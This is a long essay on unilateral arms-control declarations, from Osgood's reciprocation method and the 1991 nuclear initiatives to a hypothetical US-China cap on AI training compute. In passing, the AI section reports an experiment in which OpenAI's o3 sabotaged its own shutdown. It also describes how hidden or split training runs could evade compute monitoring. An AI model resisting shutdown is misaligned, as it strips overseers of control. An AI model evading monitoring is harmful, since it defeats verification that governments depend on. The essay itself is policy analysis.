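In 1959 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), a way to reduce a rival's distrust without first negotiating an agreement. As Bunn and Holloway describe it in *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), one side announces a concession, makes it, and invites the other side to respond, but does not insist on a concession of the same kind or of equal value. If the other side does not respond at first, the first side makes further and larger concessions in several fields.

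A state might remove 50 warheads from missiles it plans to eventually dismantle, do the work where satellites can see it, and say that it will remove more. A rival could easily dismiss the first removal as a stunt, but doing so would be harder after five removals.

### The risk that a rival pockets the concession

A rival may accept each concession and give nothing back. Under Osgood's method, the side that began the concessions will probably retaliate if the rival exploits one, but not if the rival merely fails to reciprocate.

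Khrushchev made concessions of this kind between 1953 and 1961, when he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda, said economic weakness had forced Moscow to make them, and offered nothing in return. Khrushchev was also boasting about his missiles and saying that communism would bury capitalism, so this was a poor test of whether concessions can change an enemy's mind. He abandoned his latest cuts in 1961, after Kennedy had asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin.

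Gorbachev tried again in December 1988. He told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and he set no conditions. NATO later gave up a new short-range nuclear missile and proposed limits on combat aircraft, which it had previously refused to negotiate. But a leader who gets too little in return may lose the support he needs to continue. Senior Soviet officers complained that the West had not done enough, particularly because it would not discuss naval forces, and many people who thought Gorbachev had conceded too much supported the coup against him in August 1991.

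A leader can avoid some of this criticism by acting only if the rival does something specific in return. According to Bunn and Holloway, all but one of the superpowers' reciprocated measures between 1957 and 1972 were conditional. But this record may make conditional offers look better than they are. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional offer after the Cuban missile crisis, so the leaders probably had a good idea of the answer before they made the offer. They also judge that Gorbachev's unconditional troop cuts had more important long-term results than any other measure they studied.

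### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would give up or withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for battlefields and ships. He said he would do this whether or not Moscow responded, but invited Moscow to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied with his own televised address eight days later. The table lists the main promises, drawing on Bidgood and Revill. START is the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two leaders had signed that July.

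| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical weapons on land** | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| **Tactical weapons at sea** | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; dismantle many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and submarines; store them and eliminate some |
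| **Forces on alert** | Stand down bombers, and missiles due for removal under START | Stand down bombers and 503 long-range missiles |
| **New weapons** | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| **Further steps** | Propose talks on multiple-warhead missiles, missile defence and warhead safety | Go below the START limits; stop nuclear testing for a year |

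Bush and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures in January 1992. NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service and calls these the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals so far.

The first American step was quick and easy to see. Koch (2012) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that crews at all 11 American bomber bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas the day after Bush's speech. By that evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. In a later paper with the same title, Koch (2018) adds that the whole American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994.

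Bush did more than Gorbachev had in 1985 to explain himself in private. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of the speech, and Bush then telephoned him to ask for his reaction. Bush also called Yeltsin and the main NATO allies. But Koch notes that they all heard only hours before the announcement, too late for detailed consultation. In 1985 Gorbachev had given Washington a day's notice, and Washington had held that against him, so length of notice can't explain why Bush got a better reception.

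### Why Moscow answered so quickly

Many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. They had to be persuaded to respond, and one likely argument was that doing so would save money. A Soviet official estimated that the measures Gorbachev announced would save about 11 billion roubles, at a time when the economy was in deep trouble.

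Both governments also worried about the security of the weapons. During the August coup, hardliners had detained Gorbachev in Crimea for three days, and Bush's advisers were unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its tactical weapons were scattered across republics that might soon be independent. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow responded for much the same reasons that Washington had acted.

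In the terms of the worked example, Moscow's trust threshold was probably very low. Suppose that money and safer storage made mutual withdrawal worth 4 more to Moscow than leaving its own weapons in place (G = 4), and that American cheating would have cost it only 1 (L = 1). The threshold would be

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Moscow could then sensibly have responded even if it thought Washington would probably break its promise, so its quick response is weak evidence that it believed Bush.

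The American sacrifice was modest too. The US Navy already wanted to take nuclear missiles off its surface ships. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, considered one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War had just shown how much the United States could do with precise conventional weapons. Only the Pentagon's civilian leaders seem to have had serious reservations, because they thought some of the forward-based weapons reassured allies.

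The exchange was probably due mostly to the collapse of the rivalry. By September 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the superpowers had cooperated against Iraq. Bunn and Holloway point out that the Soviet military was already moving tactical weapons out of the non-Russian republics before Bush spoke. But the end of the rivalry alone would not have produced such wide cuts in eight days. Bush could order his withdrawals without waiting for the Senate, and his example gave Gorbachev something to show his sceptical officials.

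The American response to Gorbachev's new test moratorium also suggests that circumstances mattered more than wording. He had offered a similar one in 1985, and Washington had refused. This time his pause prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose an American moratorium, which Bush signed into law in October 1992. The law still allowed some tests to check that existing warheads were safe and reliable, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to pay for them, and President Clinton extended the moratorium.

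### Doubts about whether Russia finished

Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. Talks on how to count the dismantled warheads had not produced a comprehensive agreement by 1998. Many of the weapons went into storage, and a later government could take them out again.

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, say it is certain that American surface ships no longer carry nuclear weapons, because anyone can follow American military planning and purchases. They see reasons to think Russia's surface ships don't carry them either, but are significantly less confident because Russia is more secretive.

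A government's ordinary openness can make its promises more believable even when it does nothing special to prove them, so a secretive government may keep the same promise and get less credit for it. Russia might reasonably find this unfair, but it could also publish more information.

### The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests

Rivals can easily check whether the United States is keeping its 2022 promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The United States also has a selfish reason to keep it, since debris from a test might hit American satellites.

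The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It can keep its missiles and continue to develop them, as long as it does not destroy a satellite in a test. An insincere government might have made the same promise, so the announcement alone did not show that the United States was sincere, but this matters less when anyone can see a breach.

Support for the American pledge has spread, according to Sarah Erickson, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study. The UN General Assembly took it up in resolution 77/41 in December 2022, 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it, and in 2025 Italy proposed discussing a legally binding version. Yet the major space powers had not reciprocated. Erickson also notes that the pledge has had only one General Assembly resolution, whereas Russia has every year since 2014 submitted its own proposal that no state should be the first to place weapons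 in space.

Tong Zhao, another contributor, thinks Russia and China now oppose sensible measures more strongly when the United States proposes them than when a third country does, and cites their negative responses to this pledge as an example. They may also have a more substantial objection, that a halt favours whichever country already trusts its weapon. Both explanations could hold even if Russia and China believe the United States will keep its promise.

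The superpowers managed a similar pause in the 1980s. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The Reagan administration went ahead with a test in 1985, but Congress then cut off money for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets also refrained. Bunn and Holloway say Congress continued this policy in one form or another until 1995. The United States reciprocated because Congress disagreed with the president about the value of testing.

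### Volunteering proof

A state whose compliance is harder to see can try to make it visible. Patton and Podvig call this demonstrative verification. The declaring state makes a clear promise, publishes a procedure for proving compliance, and carries it out itself. Anyone can check the result with publicly available tools such as commercial satellites. The rival does not have to negotiate or send inspectors.

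The main example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It publishes the locations of all 300, makes a secret list of 200 empty ones, and publishes a coded version of each entry on that list. Nobody can work out an entry from its code, but once the state reveals an entry, anyone can confirm that the two match. The state therefore can't change the list after publishing the codes.

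Every six months, a public lottery or another source of random numbers picks a silo from a list. A day later, the state opens that silo while satellites photograph it. The state would open only 20 silos in ten years, so it could provide considerable evidence that it was keeping its promise without revealing where most of its missiles were. This eases the conflict between transparency and security that often keeps inspectors out.

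Suppose the state secretly loaded 150 silos. Only 150 would be empty, so 50 of the 200 entries would have to be false. If the false entries were for loaded silos, each draw would have a one-in-four chance of picking one, and ten draws over five years would have a 94 per cent chance of exposing the cheating. The state could avoid being caught by emptying those 50 silos before each demonstration and refilling them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think it could hardly hide the 100 operations this would require every six months.

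A cleverer cheat would list 50 of the empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig try to guard against this by having the lottery pick two entries, which would reveal the trick if both were for the same silo. They admit that the chance of this is small. With 50 duplicates it would be about one in 400 for each draw, so the procedure would need another safeguard.

The day between the draw and the demonstration also seems a little too long. They estimate that a crew would need at least several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile, so a determined state might finish in time, though satellites might detect the work.

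The silo procedure cannot show what the state will do next year, and it is hard to apply to some moratoria. A state cannot open a random laboratory to prove that nobody there is designing a weapon. For a moratorium on nuclear testing, it could place seismometers near its test site and publish the recordings, which would go further than the stations the Soviet Union allowed in 1986. Rivals would still have to trust that the state had not moved its tests elsewhere.

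The declaring state also decides what to show, so a rival can always say that it showed the wrong thing. Russia had this problem when it displayed its disputed missile in 2019. A fixed procedure for opening a randomly drawn silo is harder to dismiss because the state does not choose the silo.

### American and Chinese site visits

In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. The report, carried in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, describes the talks as informal and preliminary. They took place mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five official nuclear powers. One source said that China raised the idea first and that the two sides had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The United States was also open to discussing test sites.

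US media reported that China and the United States were discussing possible visits to each other's nuclear facilities, but Reuters could not confirm the report, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*. Guancha presents the visits as a way to build trust, separate from the three-way arms control talks that Trump wants and Beijing rejects. But Beijing has shown some interest in openness. In March 2026 it took ambassadors and other envoys from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing.

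A retired plant is safe to show, and the offer of visits may have been equally safe to make. Former American officials told CNN that China may have floated the idea to create a good atmosphere before a summit. Paul Dean, who used to oversee American arms control policy, thought visits would be extremely valuable and that Washington should find out what China was offering. Both views are reasonable, because an insincere government could easily raise the idea but would find it harder to keep up the offer once Washington asked to see a particular tunnel on a particular date.

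Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* points out that visits would not require either country to reveal the full size of its arsenal. They might still help with narrower disputes. Visitors to Lop Nur could ask about the new tunnels there, and Chinese visitors to Nevada could see where the United States conducts its muffled chemical explosions. An American official told CNN that Washington was working on a way to verify that nobody was conducting very small tests, and might share it with the other nuclear powers later in the year.

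Trump and Xi did not discuss site visits when they met in September. American officials planned further talks before the leaders' next meeting, but the three-way summit in Shenzhen in November brought no concrete arms control agreement.

### Cost, reversibility, visibility and timing

The table compares four declarations by features that might make a rival believe them or respond.

| Declaration | Cost to the declaring state | Ease of reversal | Visibility of a breach | Timing |
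|---|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low; advisers saw little military use for them | Hard at first, since it destroyed stocks and converted plants | Low | Soviet scientists were promoting new kinds of weapons |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Low at first, higher with each extension | Easy | High for large tests | The United States was modernising its arsenal |
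| American nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Modest | Easy for stored weapons, hard for dismantled ones | Fairly high, thanks to American openness | The rivalry was ending |
| American anti-satellite moratorium, 2022 | Low | Easy | High | The rivalry was growing |

Visibility seems to matter more for belief than sacrifice or irreversibility. The 1969 renunciation involved both of those, yet it convinced Moscow less than they would suggest, probably because a secret laboratory is easy to hide. Even a visible moratorium does not guarantee that a rival will respond, as Washington's refusal in 1985 showed.

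Timing appears to explain the responses best. Moscow responded in 1991, when it had its own reasons to withdraw weapons. But timing includes several factors, among them money, weapons programmes and relations between leaders, and all of them had improved since 1985. Four cases are too few to show which factor led to the responses.

### Bidgood and Revill's advice

To rebuild trust, Bidgood and Revill recommend that a government tell its rival privately before going public, try several approaches at once and choose the moment carefully. To get a response in kind, they recommend acting when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, taking steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and building on recent agreements. To reach a new treaty, they say a government should state exactly what it is promising, show publicly that it has kept the promise, link the promise to wider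 negotiations and prepare for them.

Some of this advice has better support than the rest. The 1991 initiatives followed soon after START, which fits the suggestion to build on agreements. Russia's 2019 missile moratorium, though outside the three main cases, shows the risk of unclear wording. The advice to take costly and irreversible steps rests more on signalling theory than on the cases. The most irreversible step studied was the renunciation of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its own biological weapons programme afterwards.

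Private notice is worth giving because it has almost no downside, but comparing 1985 with 1991 does little to show how much it helps. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Bush succeeded because of his personal approach, his good relationship with Gorbachev or the size of his cuts.

Bidgood and Revill also warn against generalising from their three cases. They draw eight insights from them, so there are more possible explanations than cases to test them on. In one of the eight, they think a fair amount of trust must already exist for the other side to interpret a unilateral measure correctly, which is especially difficult for a government that wants to use the measure to create trust. Osgood hoped that a long enough series of concessions could overcome this problem, and Gorbachev's troop cuts are the best evidence that it sometimes can.

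Zhao suggests that governments that distrust each other should let others take the credit. Washington could, for example, encourage countries in the Global South to lead a campaign at the United Nations for a worldwide ban on destructive anti-satellite tests. This might make it easier for Russia and China to agree to a ban they do not oppose in principle. The approach would help less if they doubted an American promise, because they would still have to decide whether the United States would keep it.

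## Declared pauses in AI development between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has declared a pause in AI development, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose both governments announce on the same day that no company under their jurisdiction will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for R1, a well-known model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The limit would therefore allow training runs about 25 times as large as R1's. Neither government offers inspections, and either can withdraw its announcement at any time.

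### What each government could see

A training run of that size needs a lot of equipment. If a good AI chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it performs about 7.8 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a company would need about 13,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, all of them together draw about 20 megawatts, roughly as much as a small town.

Data centres and their power supplies are large and hard to hide (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). A government could photograph them from space and estimate how much electricity they use. It could also try to count chips, because few factories can make the best ones. Washington has some idea of how many American chips Chinese companies own, since they need licences to buy the advanced ones. But Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering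 few of the most advanced chips they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If they succeed, Washington will no longer be able to use licences to count their chips.

Even a government that knows about every large data centre may not know what the chips inside are doing. Companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and the declared pause limits only training. From outside, a training run above the limit may look much like a few months of heavy chatbot use, whereas a nuclear test causes tremors that can be detected. Daley adds that a cluster of chips may also do intelligence or military work.

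A lower limit would hold AI development back more, but breaches would be even harder for a rival to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 130 chips for 90 days and 0.2 megawatts, so a company could put the equipment in an ordinary office building.

### What it could miss

A company could install its 13,000 chips at a site the other government doesn't know about. It could also split the training run between ten sites with 1,300 chips each, although sending data between them would probably slow the training. Daley treats these as separate problems. To detect the hidden site, the other government has to find the chips. With the split run, it may know where all the chips are and still not notice that the ten smaller jobs are parts of one training run.

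Chips in other countries complicate the accounting further. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips rented in a Malaysian data centre, the US and Chinese governments might each think the other should stop it. Chinese companies' access to such chips already causes friction. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

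Some improvements would not break a promise to limit training compute. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit after three years would be as capable as one that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. Companies can also improve a model without a new training run, for instance by letting it reason longer before it answers.

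A company can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models, against their developers' rules.

A rival could therefore be certain that the other side was keeping its promise and still fall behind. In terms of the worked example, these other routes to progress lower G, the rival's gain from mutual restraint, because the limit protects the rival less than it seems to.

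### If a lead might last

Suppose a Chinese company secretly begins a four-month training run above the limit. Washington finds out a month after the run ends, and an American company needs four months to train a similar model. China then has a five-month lead. If Washington had found out one month into the run, the lead would have been one month. Daley similarly writes that a monitoring system provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

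The Soviet head start in nuclear testing in 1961 was of similar length and seems to have mattered little, because the United States already had a large arsenal. Five months might matter much more in AI if the new model could do AI research, because its developer could use it to build a better model, and use that one to build the next. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Nobody knows whether it would work that fast. But Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, says AI systems have already begun to help improve themselves, according to the Turkish news report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* from DonanımHaber.

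The worked example put the rival's loss from being cheated, L, at 6. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the cheating side's lead becomes permanent, and that this would cost the rival 200. The average loss is then

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 200 = 25.4,

and the trust threshold rises from 0.86 to 25.4 / 26.4, or about 0.96. A small chance of a lasting lead is enough to make a rival demand near-certainty, which it could hardly get from an announcement without inspections.

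The leading country may also become less willing to stop. Daley points out that early warning of a large training run helps a country that expects to be behind by giving it time to respond. A leader that hopes to stay ahead for good would give up part of its advantage by accepting the monitoring that provides this warning.

Fear of the technology itself lowers the threshold, because a government that thinks an unrestrained race could end in disaster for everyone gains more from mutual restraint. Raising G from 1 to 10 would lower the threshold from 0.96 to 0.72 (25.4 / 35.4). L might also fall, because training its own models would not protect the government from a disaster caused by the other side's model.

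### Why Washington doubts Beijing

Dodge and Hochberg, whose article appeared in an American think tank's journal, believe that Beijing would accept limits on AI while planning to cheat. They write that the law generally enforces treaties in the United States and allied countries, whereas Chinese Communist Party members would ensure that nobody in China obeyed the limits. In their view, China has already done this with trade agreements, taking the benefits while using its national power to avoid enforcement.

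Some argue that China would gain from a pause because it is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. China could catch up if it secretly sped up while everyone else slowed down.

Some American suspicion comes from how China already uses AI. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg note that China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation a few months earlier. Governments often spy on each other while observing arms control agreements, so the campaign is only weak evidence that China would break a limit on training.

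Smuggling could make American estimates of how many chips China has too low. The US government is investigating a chip executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. American officials have also accused China of secret nuclear testing, though the public evidence can't settle whether they are right. Anyone who believes the accusation will have little trust in a Chinese promise to pause AI development, which is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

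In late 2026, Chinese officials and experts rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown, which weakens Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing strongly prefers international arms control on AI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. A government that planned to cheat would have had good reason to welcome a slowdown, since only its rival would slow down. But Beijing may have seen little point in pretending to support one, because the Trump administration also opposed it.

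### Why Beijing doubts Washington

A Chinese official who heard the American announcement would probably consider who was ahead. If both sides kept to the limit, American companies would still have better chips and China would find it harder to catch up. Reagan objected to the Soviet nuclear test moratorium in 1985 for the same reason.

American officials have said they want to keep their country's lead in AI. Bessent told CNBC in November that this lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States suddenly promised to stop large training runs, it would therefore need to explain why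 its position had changed.

Export controls make the promise harder to believe. The rules of 16 November require exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips existed.

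Washington could reply that it controls chips because it doesn't trust Beijing to limit itself. But if it announced a limit on training and kept the controls, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the limit was meant to slow China down too. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese research organisation, says in China's state-run Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the problems it has introduced (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Lifting some controls might be a useful costly signal, since Washington would be giving up a real advantage. It would also lose more if China then cheated.

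Some Chinese experts suspect the motives of the American companies as well. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for China's AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests, should determine how AI develops. He prefers safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

China could also doubt that an American promise would last, since the United States has left several arms control treaties. China's position on nuclear weapons is that the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. If China took the same view of AI, it would expect the United States to give up more and would not be satisfied with equal limits.

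### Whether a verified limit could work

Dodge and Hochberg think monitoring could not overcome these doubts. Arms control usually works by counting and limiting weapons, but AI is a general technology with countless uses. They describe a model that can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins on the same day, without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that a better AI is the best protection against a sophisticated one.

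They take the dangers seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. They also consider it very important to find a way to control the spread of advanced AI, but they fear that international rules would help to spread it. As a precedent, they cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

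Skeptics' best argument is that compliance could be unequal. If an American company secretly broke the compute limit, an employee might tell a newspaper and the company might end up in court. A Chinese employee would take a much greater risk by speaking out, especially if the government had approved the training run. Identical promises could therefore restrain the United States more. This matters most for a treaty or a law, because a bare announcement might not bind American companies either. Washington would probably have to turn the announcement into a regulation before anyone could enforce it.

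The claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing power seems too strong. It appears in a section disclosed as largely written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The same section lists chipmaking machines, chip packaging and electricity supply as places where one country can hold another back. If a government can use these chokepoints to slow its rival, it can probably also use them to estimate how many chips the rival has.

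Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States propose an agreement based entirely on such chokepoints. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

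Governments would look for existing chips using compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would move the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones as factories produced them. To deal with better algorithms, they would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

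The agreement's advantage is that neither government has to take the other's word. Scher and colleagues admit that countries would give up useful AI, verification might leak secrets, authoritarian governments might gain some opportunities, and the United States would lose its technological lead. They think the agreement is still worthwhile because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they say many experts put the risk at about that level.

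They doubt that the United States could solve the problem alone. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even if both countries stopped, companies elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the coalition would have to bring in other states or stop the most advanced projects there.

The scheme's low thresholds make it very difficult to monitor. On the earlier assumptions, 130 hidden chips could reach the banned level in three months, and in about four months a single chip could reach the level that requires monitoring. The scheme therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips, including those that companies bought before it began. Limits on research would be even harder to check, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The coalition might still stop the largest projects, which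 need thousands of chips, even if it missed some small projects.

### When better monitoring increases suspicion

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a less ambitious deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors watch it, but would not ban large runs. Each side could go on developing AI with less chance of being surprised by the other.

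He argues that even this could make suspicion worse. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies, because access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets. AI makes the trade-off worse by making it easier to extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, reports on chip use might show how often a company runs experiments. Combined with electricity data and hiring records, they might show when its next model is due. The company's government would also have to worry about what a better AI system could learn from the same records in five years.

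A government that fears spying will share less. The other government will then be less sure that the first is complying and will ask for more access, which the first may see as further evidence of spying. Domestic opponents can add to the pressure by treating any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the deal.

Partial disclosure could make a rival more suspicious of a compute limit even if both sides were honest. Suppose Washington shows Beijing how much electricity American data centres use. Beijing notices an unexplained rise at one site and asks for the chip records, but Washington refuses because the site also does military work. Beijing now has more reason to worry than if it had never seen the electricity figures, even though the company running the site has trained nothing above the limit.

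Daley suggests ways to slow this cycle, but doubts that anyone could stop it. Monitors should learn whether a run crossed the threshold and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what they have collected. Special chips might provide cryptographic proof of whether a run crossed the threshold, as an open silo provides proof in Patton and Podvig's scheme. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a government determined to defeat it.

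He also wants experts to test monitoring systems jointly before negotiators commit to fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. That is too slow for AI, so he recommends short rounds of tests that experts can revise as the technology changes.

Daley acknowledges that his proposal works only if both governments want warning of each other's training runs. He adds that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If American leaders expect to keep their lead, they may refuse even a monitoring system that leaks nothing.

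### Talking before setting limits

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, calls for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. The best argument for starting with regular talks is that officials may have little time in a crisis to work out what has happened. If an AI system from a Chinese company broke into an American electricity grid, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered the attack. A quick explanation from a Chinese official whom American officials already knew might prevent retaliation.

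Talks could also help the two governments prepare for a later limit. If they have never agreed on how to measure training compute, they will probably disagree about whether one of them has exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Experts could discuss measurement without either country giving up any training runs. But because talks require so little of either government, a willingness to attend them gives a rival little evidence that the other would accept a limit.

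The table applies the four positions to the two announcements.

| Position | Main danger | What to do about the compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | China gains power at American expense | Do not announce it; stay ahead |
| Scher and colleagues | Someone builds an AI that nobody can control | Replace it with a lower limit and strict verification |
| Daley | Doubt and monitoring make each other worse | Begin with declared runs and narrow, tested monitoring |
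| Dialogue first | Governments misunderstand a crisis | Build contacts before attempting a limit |

Neither Dodge and Hochberg nor Scher and colleagues assume that China would keep an unverified promise. They disagree mainly about what would happen if the United States won the race. If Scher and colleagues are right, an American superintelligence could be as deadly as a Chinese one, so keeping the lead would offer little safety. Better evidence about whether companies can control their models might settle this disagreement, but better monitoring would not.

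Scher and colleagues' disagreement with Daley is easier to test. The case for strict limits would become much stronger if engineers could show that a monitoring system catches hidden training runs and reveals little else. If any system sensitive enough to be useful also leaked secrets, Daley's modest version might be the most that governments would accept.

The main objection to starting with dialogue is that it takes time. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread and AI development speeds up. After five years of talks, officials might have good relations but agree on a limit that nobody could still enforce. But a government can hold talks now, while Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

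### The talks of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of American AI companies called for slower development and for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards. The Trump administration rejected the idea and stressed its race with China, while China's foreign ministry also disagreed and warned people not to spread panic, according to Guancha.

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held a first dialogue on AI between the two governments during trade negotiations in New York that month, according to the Chinese state media report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (CCTV News, 2026).

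After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise very similar. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November.

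In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. An incident channel would let each side alert the other to serious problems. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

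Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They also still have to decide what counts as a major action.

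BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, claims that the leaders agreed on minimum safety rules for AI. The claim warrants caution. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulation, according to Mint, but he also said at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

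The United States and China had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government seems to have announced a result.

Neither country promised in these talks to stop training AI models. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing could use the channel as intended by reporting the incident promptly, and still let the company start an even larger training run the next day. The understanding on military AI does not limit training either, since it concerns who makes decisions once a system exists.

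The incident channel might still provide some evidence of Beijing's honesty. Suppose American intelligence detects a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing reports it accurately without knowing that Washington already knows. Admitting the failure would be embarrassing, so the report would be more informative than a general statement of good intentions. Several such reports might make Washington more willing to believe Chinese records of training runs. They would be weaker evidence that Beijing would keep to a compute limit when breaking it could bring a large advantage.

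### What companies have done

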